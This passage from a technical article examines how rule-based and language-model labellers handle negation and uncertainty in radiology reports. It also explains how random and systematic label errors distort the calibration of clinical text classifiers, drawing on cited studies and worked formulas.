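NegBio finds mentions with MetaMap, a program that links phrases to concepts in the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS). UMLS, a very large ontology from the US National Library of Medicine, groups the different names for the same condition, so nobody has to compile a phrase list for each disease. NegBio then applies its own rules to detect negation and uncertainty.

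Irvin and colleagues compared the two labellers on 1,000 reports from patients whose records they had not used to write the rules. Two radiologists labelled each report independently and resolved disagreements by discussion. The table shows F1 scores for edema and pneumothorax. F1 combines precision, the share of a labeller's positive labels that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases it finds. It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and a perfect score is 1.

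| Task | Edema, CheXpert | Edema, NegBio | Pneumothorax, CheXpert | Pneumothorax, NegBio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a mention | 0.993 | 0.978 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Recognising a negation | 0.962 | 0.873 | 0.977 | 0.971 |
| Recognising doubt | 0.796 | 0.535 | 0.762 | 0.167 |

CheXpert and NegBio both find nearly every mention of edema, and they differ most in recognising uncertainty. If precision and recall were equal, CheXpert's F1 score of 0.796 for uncertain mentions would mean that about one in five of its uncertain labels is wrong and that it misses about one in five hedged reports. For NegBio, both figures would be nearly one in two.

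The ontology was a bigger handicap for other findings. In detecting mentions, NegBio scored 0.660 for pneumonia and 0.647 for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), while CheXpert scored above 0.97 for both. Irvin and colleagues had switched to a hand-made list because MetaMap extracted mentions poorly from their reports.

These scores probably overstate CheXpert's performance somewhat, because the test reports came from the same hospital as the reports used to develop its rules. If about 6% of the 1,000 test reports express uncertainty about edema, the 0.796 is based on roughly 60 reports.

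### Rare diseases, diagnosis codes and weak rules

Phrase lists are practical for 14 observations, but there are between 6,000 and 8,000 rare diseases, each affecting at most five people in 10,000. *Ontology-driven and weakly supervised rare disease identification from clinical notes* (Dong, Suárez-Paniagua and colleagues, 2023) uses two ontologies to find them. SemEHR, a text-matching tool, links phrases in the notes to UMLS concepts, and a table of cross-references then links those concepts to the Orphanet Rare Disease Ontology. The method goes through UMLS because it has many more synonyms than the Orphanet ontology.

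The first link, from phrase to concept, is the weak point. "HD" can mean Huntington disease, hemodialysis or hospital day, and the matching tool tends to assign an ambiguous abbreviation to the same concept regardless of context. The team therefore added a filter. Two rules, one based on the length of the phrase and the other on how often the supposed disease appears, automatically labeled 127,150 matches as right or wrong. The team then trained a language model on those labels to classify matches by their context. On matches that people had checked, the filter raised precision by more than 30 to 50 percentage points with almost no loss of recall.

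The diagnosis codes that hospital staff assign to each stay, usually from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), are another source of labels. They are free for developers to use but can be badly incomplete. Most of the rare-disease cases that Dong and colleagues found in the notes were missing from the codes, partly because the ICD has no precise code for many rare diseases. A classifier trained on such codes would learn to mark a disease absent in notes that plainly describe it. The codes may be more complete for common conditions. They also apply to the whole stay, which is a drawback for conditions that come and go, like edema, because an X-ray report describes only one moment of the stay.

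A fourth approach is to write several rough rules and combine them. Software can estimate how reliable each rule is from how often it agrees with the others and weight its vote accordingly, so no single rule has to be good. According to Smit and colleagues, earlier work on medical images showed that less than eight hours of clinicians' time spent on such rules could produce training labels nearly as useful as large hand-labelled sets that had taken months or years.

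Jo, Park and Sim (2026), in *Automated Extraction of Postoperative Cancer Recurrence and Metastasis From Computed Tomography*, combined rules with clustering, which groups similar texts. They used CT reports from cancer patients after surgery at Asan Medical Center in Seoul to identify whether the cancer had returned (recurrence) or spread (metastasis). They first labelled every report without the word stem "recur" or "metas" as negative. They then accepted a remaining report as negative, without a clinician's review, if it belonged to a group that the rules had consistently labelled negative. A radiologist later checked the labels from this second step and found that 1 of 486 reports labelled negative for recurrence and 19 of 953 labelled negative for metastasis were actually positive.

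Combining rules helps only if their mistakes are at least partly independent, and those of CheXpert and NegBio sometimes aren't.

### Language models as labellers

The simplest way to use a language model as a labeller is to train it on a rule-based labeller's output and then correct it with a small number of trusted labels. Smit and colleagues trained a version of BERT, a language model from 2018, first on CheXpert's labels for the Stanford reports and then on 1,000 reports that radiologists had labelled. They translated these 1,000 reports into German and back to vary the wording.

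They tested the result, CheXbert, on 687 reports from MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection. Its average F1 over the 14 observations was 0.798, compared with 0.743 for CheXpert and 0.805 for a second radiologist. CheXpert was already fairly good at labeling edema, so the gain there was only 0.017, which is within the margin of error.

The team also tested a model trained only on CheXpert's labels. It reproduced those labels almost perfectly on new Stanford reports, with an F1 of 0.977, but scored 0.755 against radiologists' labels in Boston. Some of that drop may come from the change of hospital. Even so, a developer with just automatic labels to test against would have seen only the first score.

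Jo and colleagues found a larger gap between rules and a trained model. On 300 reports split evenly between positive, negative and uncertain, their rules were right about recurrence in 68.0% of cases and their fine-tuned language model in 97.3%. The model's figure may be too high because one physician labelled both the training and test reports, in a process that included reviewing the model's predictions.

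The even split also favours the language model, because the rules do worst on positive and uncertain reports. In a separate comparison with a more realistic mix of mostly negative reports, the rules were 88.6% accurate for recurrence and the best model was 92.6% accurate. For metastasis the figures were 88.5% and 89.5%, and about half of the language models did worse than the rules.

Developers can also skip the training and ask a general-purpose language model for a label. The main worry is how such a model treats hedges. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) collected 1,200 discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports, and marked 9,184 findings and the words that showed how sure the writer was. They used five levels: definitely absent, probable, possible, undetermined, and mentioned only as something to check.

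Three models from 2025 (gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) then summarised each document for another clinician or rewrote it in plain language for the patient. With ordinary instructions, the models kept between 33% and 55% of the findings. Of those they kept, 38% to 45% lost their hedge and became definite statements. Changes toward more doubt were rare, at 1% to 2%.

An instruction to preserve hedges reduced the share of definite statements to between 24% and 40%. The best combination of model and task kept the original level of certainty for 62.5% of the findings.

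These percentages roughly show how the models treat hedges. About a third of the marked findings are plain denials such as "no evidence of" a disease, so the rate for real hedges could be higher or lower. The benchmark also uses rules to identify findings and hedges, and reviewers judged 82% of a sample correct. Stronger models released since the test may preserve hedges better.

This test measured rewriting, and the models could perform quite differently at labelling. In a second experiment, Du and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 short passages and asked it to pick one of the five levels for a named finding. It chose the same level as the benchmark in 78.4% of cases. It almost always recognised denials (F1 of 0.95) and scored lowest on "possible" (0.67) and "probable" (0.72). The benchmark contains errors, so the model may have been right in some of the disagreements.

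Scores for "possible" and "probable" rose by about ten points when the model was given several findings at once and had to rank them. This result is consistent with Rabaey and colleagues' use of pairwise comparisons.

It seems that the models can recognise a hedge when asked about it but often drop it when writing fluent text. If a developer summarises long notes with a language model and then labels the summaries, a summary may turn "possible edema" into "edema", which the labeller would then mark as positive. Labelling the original notes avoids this risk.

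### How a hedge becomes a training label

Even when a labeller correctly outputs "uncertain" for a hedged report, most classifiers need a yes or a no to learn from. The developer can leave out the hedged reports, count them all as positive or all as negative, assign yes or no at random, or keep "uncertain" as a third class.

The table shows what happens when 100 hedged reports are used for training. It uses the first section's invented figure that clinicians would find edema in 40% of the reports with an uncertain label. A label is wrong if it differs from what the clinicians would find. The last column assumes that the model learns to recognise hedged wording and fits its labels well.

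| Treatment of the uncertain label | Wrong labels among 100 | Probability of edema the model learns for hedged reports |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the reports out | None, but 100 fewer reports | A guess based on reports without hedges |
| Count as positive | 60 | Near 100% |
| Count as negative | 40 | Near 0% |
| Assign at random, half positive | About 50 | Near 50% |
| Assign at random, 40% positive | About 48 | Near 40% |
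| Keep as a third class | None | None directly, only the chance of an "uncertain" label |

Labeling every hedged note negative produces the fewest wrong labels of the four methods that force a yes or no, but it trains the model to predict almost no risk for a group in which 40% of patients have edema. Labeling a random 40% of these notes positive produces more wrong labels but a much better probability. However, the developer needs trusted labels to learn that 40% is the right share, and the model will still give "probably edema" and "edema cannot be excluded" roughly the same probability.

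With a third class, the developer has to decide what to do with the probability the model assigns to "uncertain". When Irvin and colleagues used this method, they ignored that probability at test time and rescaled the other two to sum to 100%. In the first section's example, a model gave a report probabilities of 15% positive, 60% uncertain and 25% negative. Rescaling gives a positive probability of 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.25), or 37.5%. That happens to be close to the 39% calculated there with clinicians' frequencies, but the two can differ widely. A report with probabilities of 98% uncertain, 1% positive and 1% negative would get 50% however many such patients have edema.

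Irvin and colleagues compared several treatments of hedged cases by training image models, which take the X-ray itself as input. Besides the methods above, they tried training a first model without the hedged cases and using its predicted probabilities as labels for them. They did not test random assignment. The next table shows AUROC on 200 X-ray studies that three radiologists had labelled. Atelectasis is the collapse of part of a lung, and consolidation means that fluid or other material has filled the lung's air spaces.

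| Treatment of the uncertain label | Atelectasis | Cardiomegaly | Consolidation | Edema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.938 | 0.934 |
| Count as negative | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.932 | 0.929 |
| Count as positive | 0.858 | 0.832 | 0.899 | 0.941 |
| Use a first model's probability | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.939 | 0.935 |
| Keep as a third class | 0.821 | 0.854 | 0.937 | 0.928 |

The best treatment of hedges varies by finding. Counting them as positive was best for atelectasis and worst for consolidation. However, the gap between the best and worst treatments was statistically significant only for atelectasis and cardiomegaly. For edema, the treatments were within 0.013 of one another, so there is little reason to prefer any of them.

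The team attributes this to radiologists using hedges differently for different findings. "Possible atelectasis" often describes the explanation the radiologist thinks is most likely, and the team suspects the same of "possible mild pulmonary edema". CheXpert labels both findings uncertain in the very common phrase "atelectasis versus consolidation", but the radiologists who looked at the images often decided that atelectasis was present and consolidation was not.

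A second comparison used a larger set of 500 studies. Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models*, trained image models on CheXpert's labels with all hedges counted as negative or all as positive. Counting them as positive raised AUROC for edema from 0.88 to 0.91 and lowered it for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) from 0.92 to 0.90. For a widened outline of the heart and the central chest, AUROC fell from 0.69 to 0.30, so the model usually ranked patients with the condition below patients without it. CheXpert has 10,148 uncertain labels and 9,020 positive ones for that finding, so most of the examples counted as positive came from reports that were uncertain about it.

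Counting hedges as positive improved the labels' agreement with the radiologists' reading of the images, raising the average F1 from 0.48 to 0.53. But the average AUROC of models trained on those labels fell from 0.84 to 0.79. Developers therefore can't choose how to label hedges based on label accuracy alone.

These AUROC figures come from image models, and text classifiers may behave differently. An image model that learns from "possible edema" is given only the X-ray, which may well look borderline, and not the hedged wording. A text classifier is given the words "possible edema" and can learn to assign them whatever label the developer chose. That choice of label may therefore affect a text classifier's probabilities more directly, which AUROC would not show.

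The treatment of hedges also affects test scores. Jo and colleagues' language model was 95.0% accurate for metastasis with three classes. Accuracy rose to 96.7% when they merged the uncertain class with the negative class, and to 99.0% when they removed every case that either the clinician or the model had labelled uncertain. The 99.0% figure does not measure how the system handles doubtful reports, which are the ones most likely to need a human reviewer.

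### Random and systematic errors

Some labelling errors are random, meaning they are unrelated to what the report describes. Human labellers make such errors. The physician in Jo and colleagues' study labelled some reports twice and gave a different answer the second time in 3% of cases for recurrence and 6% for metastasis. Other errors are systematic, meaning the same kind of wording gets the same wrong label every time. A set of rules always gives the same label to the same text, so its errors are mostly systematic, and a larger training set only repeats them.

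A model can sometimes overcome scattered errors in its training labels. CheXpert didn't recognise the misspelling "cariomegaly" and left the label blank, but the BERT model that Smit and colleagues trained only on CheXpert's labels labelled it correctly. A model is more likely to learn systematic errors. CheXpert labelled a heart that was "slightly larger but still within normal range" as enlarged, and labelled a medical device as present when the report described its removal. The model trained only on CheXpert's labels made both mistakes, but CheXbert, which had also learned from the radiologists' labels, avoided them.

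CheXpert labels a mention positive by default, so it produces a false positive when it fails to recognise a negation. In "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture", it missed that the "no" also applies to the fracture, and labelled the fracture positive. Training on such labels would teach a classifier to overstate the risk for reports with that wording.

These errors are common in the public datasets. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025), two radiologists looked at 120 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from the Stanford collection and recorded whether they agreed with the CheXpert label. Each radiologist agreed with 49% to 59% of the labels in each collection. Agreement was highest for "no finding" (75% to 85%) and much lower for pneumonia (15% to 45%) and pneumothorax (20% to 40%). One report that ended "No focal consolidation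 to suggest pneumonia" had a positive label for pneumonia.

Rafferty and Rajan then checked the written reports for cases where at least one radiologist had rejected the label. In the Stanford collection, the report supported the radiologist in 64 of 70 cases, and the pattern in MIMIC-CXR was similar. The labeller therefore introduced most of these errors, and a better one could have avoided them.

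The sample had 20 images for each of six labels, five of them diseases, so it mainly tests positive labels. Most labels in the full collections are negative or blank, so the results don't mean that about half of all the labels are wrong. Agreement was also low for "lung cancer" (15% to 40%), but CheXpert has no such label, so the study used its broader "lung lesion" label. The radiologists also disagreed with each other on about 20% of the images. They did not review edema, for which the labellers do better than for pneumonia.

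**Implicit doubt.** Radiologists can leave a question open without using a hedge. If a report describes the heart's outline as "unchanged", the reader can't tell whether it was normal before. CheXpert labelled one such report negative for a widened outline, while CheXbert correctly labelled it uncertain. Rules may also mistake wording for doubt. In Jo and colleagues' reports, "rule out" sometimes expressed a suspicion and sometimes only gave the reason for the scan, but their rules labelled it uncertain in both cases.

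A trained model can learn a false rule that its labeler doesn't use. The BERT model trained on CheXpert's labels marked a report of "acute and/or chronic pulmonary edema" as uncertain, probably because of the "and/or", although the radiologist was unsure only how long the edema had been there. CheXpert had labelled the report correctly.

**Reports that differ from the image.** A labeller that reads every report perfectly will still produce wrong labels if the report leaves something out. In the *VisualCheXbert* study, Jain and colleagues found 101 cases out of 500 in which radiologists saw an enlarged heart on the X-ray but the impression did not indicate it. Intensive care patients have repeated X-rays, and radiologists often mention an enlarged heart only if something has changed. Sometimes the finding is in the body of the report but not in the impression, which is the only part that CheXpert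 reads. In one case, the radiologist had failed to mention fluid around the lung.

For edema, the mismatch is often in the opposite direction, as with the "decreased" edema in the first section. A radiologist who labelled edema from the reports had an F1 between 0.45 and 0.58 against the image readers, depending on how uncertain labels were counted. CheXpert's labels scored 0.46 when uncertain labels were counted as negative and 0.53 when they were counted as positive. The rules therefore did about as well as a human reading the same text, and most of the remaining disagreement is between the reports and the images.

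Jain and colleagues tried to close this gap by training a language model to predict an image model's labels for the X-ray from the report alone. This raised the average F1, weighted by how common each finding was, from 0.55 to 0.73. For edema, the score was 0.54, almost the same as CheXpert's 0.53. A developer would need labels from people who have seen the X-rays to learn whether a patient's lungs contain fluid, and not just whether the report mentions it.

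## What wrong labels do to a model's confidence

A classifier trained on automatic labels learns the probability that the labeller would mark a report positive. That probability equals the patient's chance of having the disease only if the labeller makes no mistakes or its mistakes cancel out. Otherwise, the model's confidence can be too low or far too high, depending on which reports the labeller gets wrong and how long the model is trained.

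### Log loss and the label

Take all the reports with a particular wording, and suppose the labeller marks a share q of them positive. If the model gives these reports a probability f of being positive, its average log loss on them is

−q × log f − (1 − q) × log(1 − f)

The loss is lowest where its slope, −q / f + (1 − q) / (1 − f), equals zero, which happens only at f = q. The true rate of edema doesn't enter this calculation, so if the labeller marks 30 of 100 such reports positive, the loss is lowest at 30%, whether 10 or 60 of the patients have edema. A real model only approximates q, since it is trained on few reports with exactly the same wording. More training data brings it closer to q, even if q differs from the true rate of edema.

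To see how far q can be from the truth, let p be the true probability of edema for these reports. Let r0 be the share of patients without edema whom the labeller marks positive, and r1 the share of patients with edema whom it marks negative. Positive labels then come from two sources, the true cases that the labeller recognises and the false ones that it adds:

learned probability = (1 − r1) × p + r0 × (1 − p) = r0 + (1 − r0 − r1) × p

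Poyiadzi, Twomey and colleagues (2021) derive this formula in *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise*, assuming that r0 and r1 are the same for every report and add up to less than 1. The probability rises in a straight line from r0, for a patient who certainly has no edema, to 1 − r1, for a patient who certainly has it. Epidemiologists know the same relation, but call 1 − r1 the sensitivity of a record and 1 − r0 its specificity. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* applies it to diagnosis codes for hepatitis C to work out how common the infection would be if the codes were right.

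The table shows what a model learns from two imperfect labellers.

| True risk of edema | Learned if 10% of all labels are flipped at random | Learned if r0 = 1% and r1 = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 11.6% | 2.4% |
| 12% | 19.6% | 9.3% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 35.5% |
| 75% | 70.0% | 52.8% |
| 100% | 90.0% | 70.0% |

With random flips, both error rates are 10%. A patient with a true risk of 2% gets a learned probability of 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.02, or 11.6%. At the 10% threshold from the earlier example, where a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the clinician acts, although leaving the patient alone would be much better (an expected loss of 0.18 against 0.98). The clinician also acts on every other patient with a nonzero risk, because their learned probabilities are all above 10%.

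The second labeller produces few false positives but misses 30% of real cases. Diagnosis codes can make the same errors, and so can rules that treat a finding as absent whenever the report doesn't mention it. A patient with a true risk of 12% now gets a predicted risk of 0.01 + 0.69 × 0.12, or 9.3%, and the clinician does nothing. The same happens to everyone with a true risk between 10% and 13%.

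The formula can also be run backwards to find the true risk behind a model's output. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) shows that every threshold on the true risk has an exact counterpart on the learned risk. A clinician who applies a 10% threshold to the second model's output is really applying 13%, as if a miss were less than seven times as bad as a false alarm. Random flips lower the real threshold instead. If only 5% of labels are flipped, it drops to 5.6%, as if a miss were 17 times as bad.

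Low thresholds are especially sensitive to r0, the rate at which the labeller marks healthy patients as having the disease, because most patients are healthy and each of them gets a learned risk of at least r0. For a disease that affects 1% of patients, a labeller that never misses a case and wrongly marks one healthy patient in a hundred is very accurate by most standards, but it roughly doubles the average learned risk.

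Some clinical text has higher label error rates than those in the table. For *Clinical temporal relation extraction with long-context transformers*, a physician checked 200 rule-assigned labels on hospital notes and judged 40 of them wrong (20%, interval 15% to 26%). Those labels recorded the order of events, not diagnoses, so the rate doesn't transfer directly to edema.

### Why accuracy hides the damage

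Random flips don't change the row for a 50% risk, since 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.50 is 0.50. Every risk above 50% stays above it and every risk below stays below, so a program that predicts edema above 50% makes the same predictions as before, and its accuracy is the same too. When r0 and r1 differ, the learned value at a true risk of 50% is (1 + r0 − r1) / 2, and some decisions change. With the second labeller, the model predicts edema only once a patient's true risk reaches 71%.

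AUROC shows even less, because the learned probability rises whenever the true one does, so both kinds of error leave the ranking of patients unchanged. Menon and colleagues prove that a developer who maximises AUROC on noisy labels also maximises it on correct ones. They prove the same for minimising balanced error, which is the average of a yes-or-no classifier's error rates on patients with and without the disease. They also present evidence that essentially no other measure has this property.

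Suppose training on labels with 10% random flips had distorted the calibrated probabilities of the invented classifier from the earlier sections. Measured against the true labels, accuracy would stay at 92.6% and AUROC at 0.88, but ECE would rise from 0 to 0.085. At a 10% threshold, net benefit per 1,000 reports would fall from 100.0 to 37.8, the same as acting on every report.

If the test labels had the same flips, the developer would measure an AUROC of 0.72, which understates the model's performance. The measured ECE would be zero, because the model's probabilities match the labeller's frequencies perfectly. A model that flags everyone can therefore get a perfect score on a calibration check against automatic labels.

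Predictions of heart disease in Dutch general practice show the same pattern with real patients. *Developing Clinical Prediction Models Using Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data* varied how first cardiovascular events were identified from the records, for instance by using diagnosis codes alone. This changed the share of patients counted as cases, and calibration shifted with it, but the model ranked patients essentially as well as before.

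Poyiadzi and colleagues offer a way to detect unequal error rates without a set of trusted labels. An expert picks cases that are truly undecidable, with a risk of about 50%, and the developer checks whether the model's probability for them differs from 50% by more than chance allows. A model trained on the second labeller's labels would fail this test, since it would give undecidable cases a probability of 35.5%. The team developed the method for logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and designed it not to flag equal error rates, because these do not bias decisions at a 50% threshold. For a clinic with a 10% threshold, however, equal error rates are the more harmful of the two cases in the table.

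### What Olmin and Lindsten proved

The formula assumes that a labeller errs equally often on every report of a given class. Olmin and Lindsten (2022), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, let the error rate vary from one input to the next, so an ambiguous report may have a higher rate than a clear one. They still assume that, for any given input, a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes and the correct label is more likely than each wrong one. With K classes, the error rate must therefore be below (K − 1) / K, or 50% when there are two.

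In their analysis, a flexible model trained on unlimited data with log loss, or any other loss that rewards accurate probabilities, finds the same class most probable as it would with correct labels, so the decision boundaries don't move. But on average it spreads its probability more evenly over the classes (higher entropy), and its probabilities are no longer calibrated against the truth. In an illustration with two classes of points arranged in circles, a small network trained with 20% of its labels flipped was 98.4% accurate on correct test labels, compared with 99.2% for the same network trained on correct labels. The network trained on flipped labels was visibly less certain over much of the input.

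When the label error rate varies between reports, a model can rank patients in the wrong order of risk. Suppose a clearly worded report has a true risk of 12% and no label errors, and a confusing one has a true risk of 2% and a label error rate of 30%. The model learns 12% for the first and 30.8% for the second. Both predictions are below 50%, like the true risks, so accuracy doesn't change, but the lower-risk patient now comes first in the queue.

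Researchers have proposed training with noise-robust losses, which have the same best solution whether or not the labels are noisy. The best-known example is mean absolute error. Its expected value for one report is 2q(1 − f) + 2(1 − q)f, where q is the probability that the label is positive and f is the model's predicted probability. This is a straight line in f, so the loss is minimized by predicting 100% if q is at least one half and 0% otherwise. Noise that doesn't move q across one half has no effect on the best prediction, which makes the loss robust, but a patient with a 40% risk gets a prediction of 0%. Olmin and Lindsten prove that no loss in this family guarantees calibrated probabilities, even with perfect labels. For a decision with a 10% threshold, such a loss would do more harm than the label noise it is meant to address.

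In experiments on images of handwritten digits with up to half of the labels flipped, networks trained with log loss overfitted. They ended up matching nearly all their training labels, including the wrong ones, while their accuracy on correct test labels fell. Networks trained with mean absolute error seemed to avoid this. But when they started from the weights of the log-loss networks, they fitted the wrong labels too, and reached a lower training loss than before. They had seemed to avoid overfitting only because their training got stuck early.

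These results all assume a narrow kind of label noise. Olmin and Lindsten note that their negative results also apply to more complex noise, because a guarantee that fails in a simple case cannot hold in general. The reassuring result about decision boundaries does not extend in the same way. Clinical labellers routinely break its assumption, because a rule that misreads a phrase has a 100% error rate on that wording.

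### Random noise makes models underconfident

Noisy labels can make a model underconfident or confidently wrong, depending on the type of error and the stage of training. The second effect is closer to what Liu and colleagues had in mind when they worried about overfitting to automatic labels.

The formula explains the first claim. Random flips pull every probability towards the middle, so the model's confidence in its prediction falls while the prediction stays the same. In the invented classifier with 10% flips, average confidence is 84.1% and accuracy is 92.6%. The effect of random flips is similar to that of label smoothing, a technique in which developers deliberately soften the training labels to keep a model from becoming overconfident.

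Khan and Misri (2026) tested the effect of wrong labels directly in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*. They fine-tuned Laya, a model that reads a message and a question with fixed answer options and returns a probability for each option. The 2,818 training messages were non-clinical texts, such as support requests and reports of hardware faults, that a language model had written and labelled. Khan and Misri replaced a share of the training labels with wrong ones and tested every version of the model on the same 1,065 messages with unaltered labels.

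| Wrong labels added to training data | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (four runs) | 86.9% | 93.5% | +6.6 points | 0.070 |
| 10%, at random | 86.7% | 82.1% | −4.6 points | 0.064 |
| 20%, at random | 83.5% | 71.2% | −12.3 points | 0.131 |
| 40%, at random | 78.1% | 53.8% | −24.3 points | 0.244 |
| 20%, to the most easily confused option | 79.4% | 72.2% | −7.2 points | 0.089 |

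The model began overconfident and became steadily more underconfident as random errors increased. The multi-class version of the label-noise formula predicts that its starting confidence of 93.5% would fall to about 84%, 75% and 57% at the three levels of random noise. The observed values are a little lower each time. Khan and Misri suggest this may be because Laya's training ends with a step that rescales its confidence to fit some held-back training examples, which also contained wrong labels in the noisy runs. Their design can't separate the effect of this step from the effect the formula describes, and they trained each noisy version only once.

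With 10% random label errors, ECE and accuracy were almost the same as with none, but the model had gone from overstating its certainty to understating it, a change that neither metric shows.

In the last row, each wrong label was the option the model already found hardest to tell from the right one. Accuracy fell more than twice as far as with random errors at the same rate, probably because the model switched to the rival option in close cases. The model was still underconfident, so errors that favour one class are not enough to make a model overconfident on average, as long as most of the labels for each kind of message remain correct.

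A classifier can stay fairly accurate even when most of its training labels are randomly wrong. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) trained BERT to sort news articles into four topics, and its accuracy dropped by only about 10% when they flipped 70% of the training labels. Olmin and Lindsten's limit for four classes is 75%, so the correct topic was still the most common label for any kind of article. The team did not report confidence, but the formula predicts only about 30% even for an article whose topic is obvious, although the model would be right most of the time.

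### Memorised noise makes them confidently wrong

The argument so far assumes that a model averages over similar reports, but a large network can also fit each training report individually. If one of ten similar reports has a wrong label, averaging gives all ten a 10% probability of that label. A network that trains for long enough can instead learn to give the mislabeled report a probability near 100% and the other nine near 0%.

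*ProSelfLC* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2022) tracked how confidence changed as networks trained on photographs from 100 categories, with some labels flipped at random. Early on, the networks learned the general patterns, and their confidence was far below their accuracy. The gap widened with more noise and was largest at around 21,000 training steps, when the networks began to fit the wrong labels. By the end of training, they were overconfident on the mislabelled photographs and underconfident on the correctly labelled ones.

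On new photographs, the final gap, measured as average confidence minus accuracy over the whole set, was small. This doesn't show that the individual confidence scores were reliable, because confident mistakes and correct answers given with low confidence can cancel out. Networks trained this way also usually classify new images poorly.

Memorised errors can also spread to new cases. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) labelled 30% of dog photographs as cats and trained a network until it fitted every label. It then classified roughly 30% of new dogs as cats, while the other categories were unaffected. According to the label-noise formula, the network should have given each dog a 30% probability of being a cat and classified them all as dogs. In a clinic, a 30% probability might prompt a second look, which a wrong classification with no sign of doubt would not.

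Text models also memorise wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues note that BERT reaches a peak in accuracy and then, if training continues, memorises the wrong labels and gets much worse. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels (2025)* uses a text classifier's confidence to gauge memorisation, on the grounds that the model's confidence in a text's label rises as it memorises the text. Stopping training early helps. Developers decide when to stop by checking the model on a validation set, examples kept out of training, and Zhu and colleagues found that noisy labels on these examples are often good enough. But early stopping returns the model to the underconfident phase, so its probabilities are still not calibrated.

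Long training harms calibration even when no one has added errors to the labels. Khan and Misri trained on their smallest set, 143 messages, for 54 passes instead of four. Accuracy rose from 74.3% to 76.2%, a difference that could be chance, while ECE tripled from 0.067 to 0.206. A hospital with few labelled notes could easily train for too long if it watched accuracy alone.

### Systematic errors

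Confident mistakes do not require memorisation. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) gives the label-noise formula a more general form in which r0 and r1 depend on the input x:

learned probability = r0(x) + (1 − r0(x) − r1(x)) × p(x)

A rule-based labeller's error rate on a given wording is usually close to 0 or 1. CheXpert labelled the fracture in "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture" as positive, so for reports with that phrase r0(x) is 1 and r1(x) is 0. The formula then gives 1 + 0 × p(x), so the learned probability is 100% whatever the true probability p(x) is.

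False reassurance arises in the same way. NegBio labels edema as negative when a report says it is "not excluded". For that wording r1(x) is 1, and a model trained on NegBio's labels would learn a probability of zero. If clinicians would find edema in 40% of such reports, the model is 100% confident that there is none but right only 60% of the time. It is overconfident by 40 points, in the direction that leaves patients untreated. More such reports would only make the model more confident, and stopping training early would help little, since the error is part of the pattern that the model learns first.

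The best evidence that this happens in text comes from the other half of Zhu and colleagues' experiment. They used news headlines in two West African languages, Hausa and Yorùbá, that keyword rules had labelled. For example, the rules put a headline naming an African country or capital in the class "Africa". About a third of the Yorùbá labels and half of the Hausa labels were wrong. Training on the Hausa labels lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 35%, far more than the 10% it lost when 70% of labels were wrong at random.

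The team also compared BERT's loss on correctly and wrongly labelled training examples when training stopped. Loss is low when the model gives an example's label a high probability, so the comparison shows how well BERT had fitted each kind of label. With random errors, the losses of the two groups hardly overlapped, and loss alone separated them with an AUROC above 0.90. With keyword errors the separation was much worse, which the team takes to mean that BERT fits the wrong labels about as fast as the correct ones. Four methods for handling label noise improved the result by less than 1.5%. One of them used the true average error rates, which suggests that knowing r0 and r1 for a whole dataset isn't enough when the errors depend on wording.

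Clinical evidence is consistent with this but less direct. Smit and colleagues' model, trained only on CheXpert's labels, repeated some of CheXpert's characteristic mistakes. Rafferty and Rajan conclude that chest X-ray models in general are prone to learning their datasets' errors instead of the disease. Neither study measured how confident a text classifier was when it repeated a labeller's mistake. The formula predicts high confidence, and the keyword experiment supports that prediction, but the experiment used news headlines.

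But the same model also corrected some of the labeller's mistakes. Besides the misspelling mentioned earlier, Smit and colleagues list a finding that CheXpert's rules had marked as positive and the model correctly marked as uncertain. The likely reason is that a model learns a labeller's error as a pattern only if it can tell the affected reports from the rest. To the model, a report with an odd spelling or an unusual hedge still resembles hundreds of others with correct labels, which outweigh the wrong one. If the rule fails on a common and distinctive phrase, there are no similar reports with correct labels to outweigh the errors.

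Most sets of automatic labels contain both random and systematic errors, so a model trained on them can be underconfident on plainly worded reports and overconfident on a few awkward phrases. Its average confidence might still be close to its accuracy, and a reliability diagram of all reports could hide both problems.

Hedged reports are probably the most common source of systematic error, because developers often force them into yes or no. A soft label instead records a probability, such as 40%, which a model trained with log loss then learns to predict. De Vries and Thierens (2024), in *Learning with Confidence*, tested this on hospital patients with a suspected urinary tract infection, for whom experts had recorded how sure they were. Models trained on soft labels predicted the experts' yes-or-no verdicts as well as ordinary models did, and gave more accurate confidence estimates.

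The benefit of soft labels depends on their quality. In a simulation with random errors in the soft labels and none in the yes-or-no labels, the soft labels were better only up to about 50 examples. With more examples, the correct yes-or-no labels gave a more precise estimate of the same uncertainty. With automatic labeling, some of the yes-or-no labels are wrong too, so that alternative isn't available.

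Overconfidence also leads to wrong labels when a model labels its own training data. Developers often let a first model label new cases and keep only those above a confidence cut-off. *Supervised vs. adversarially pre-trained pseudo-label generators*, a study of breast tissue images, used a cut-off of 85%, but fewer than 85% of the labels it kept were correct because the models overstated their certainty. The two models found about 89% of the tumour images but also labelled 27% and 33% of the healthy ones as tumour. A model trained on these labels would learn from those mistakes as if they were correct. Clinical notes labelled by a language model and filtered by its stated confidence would carry the same risk.

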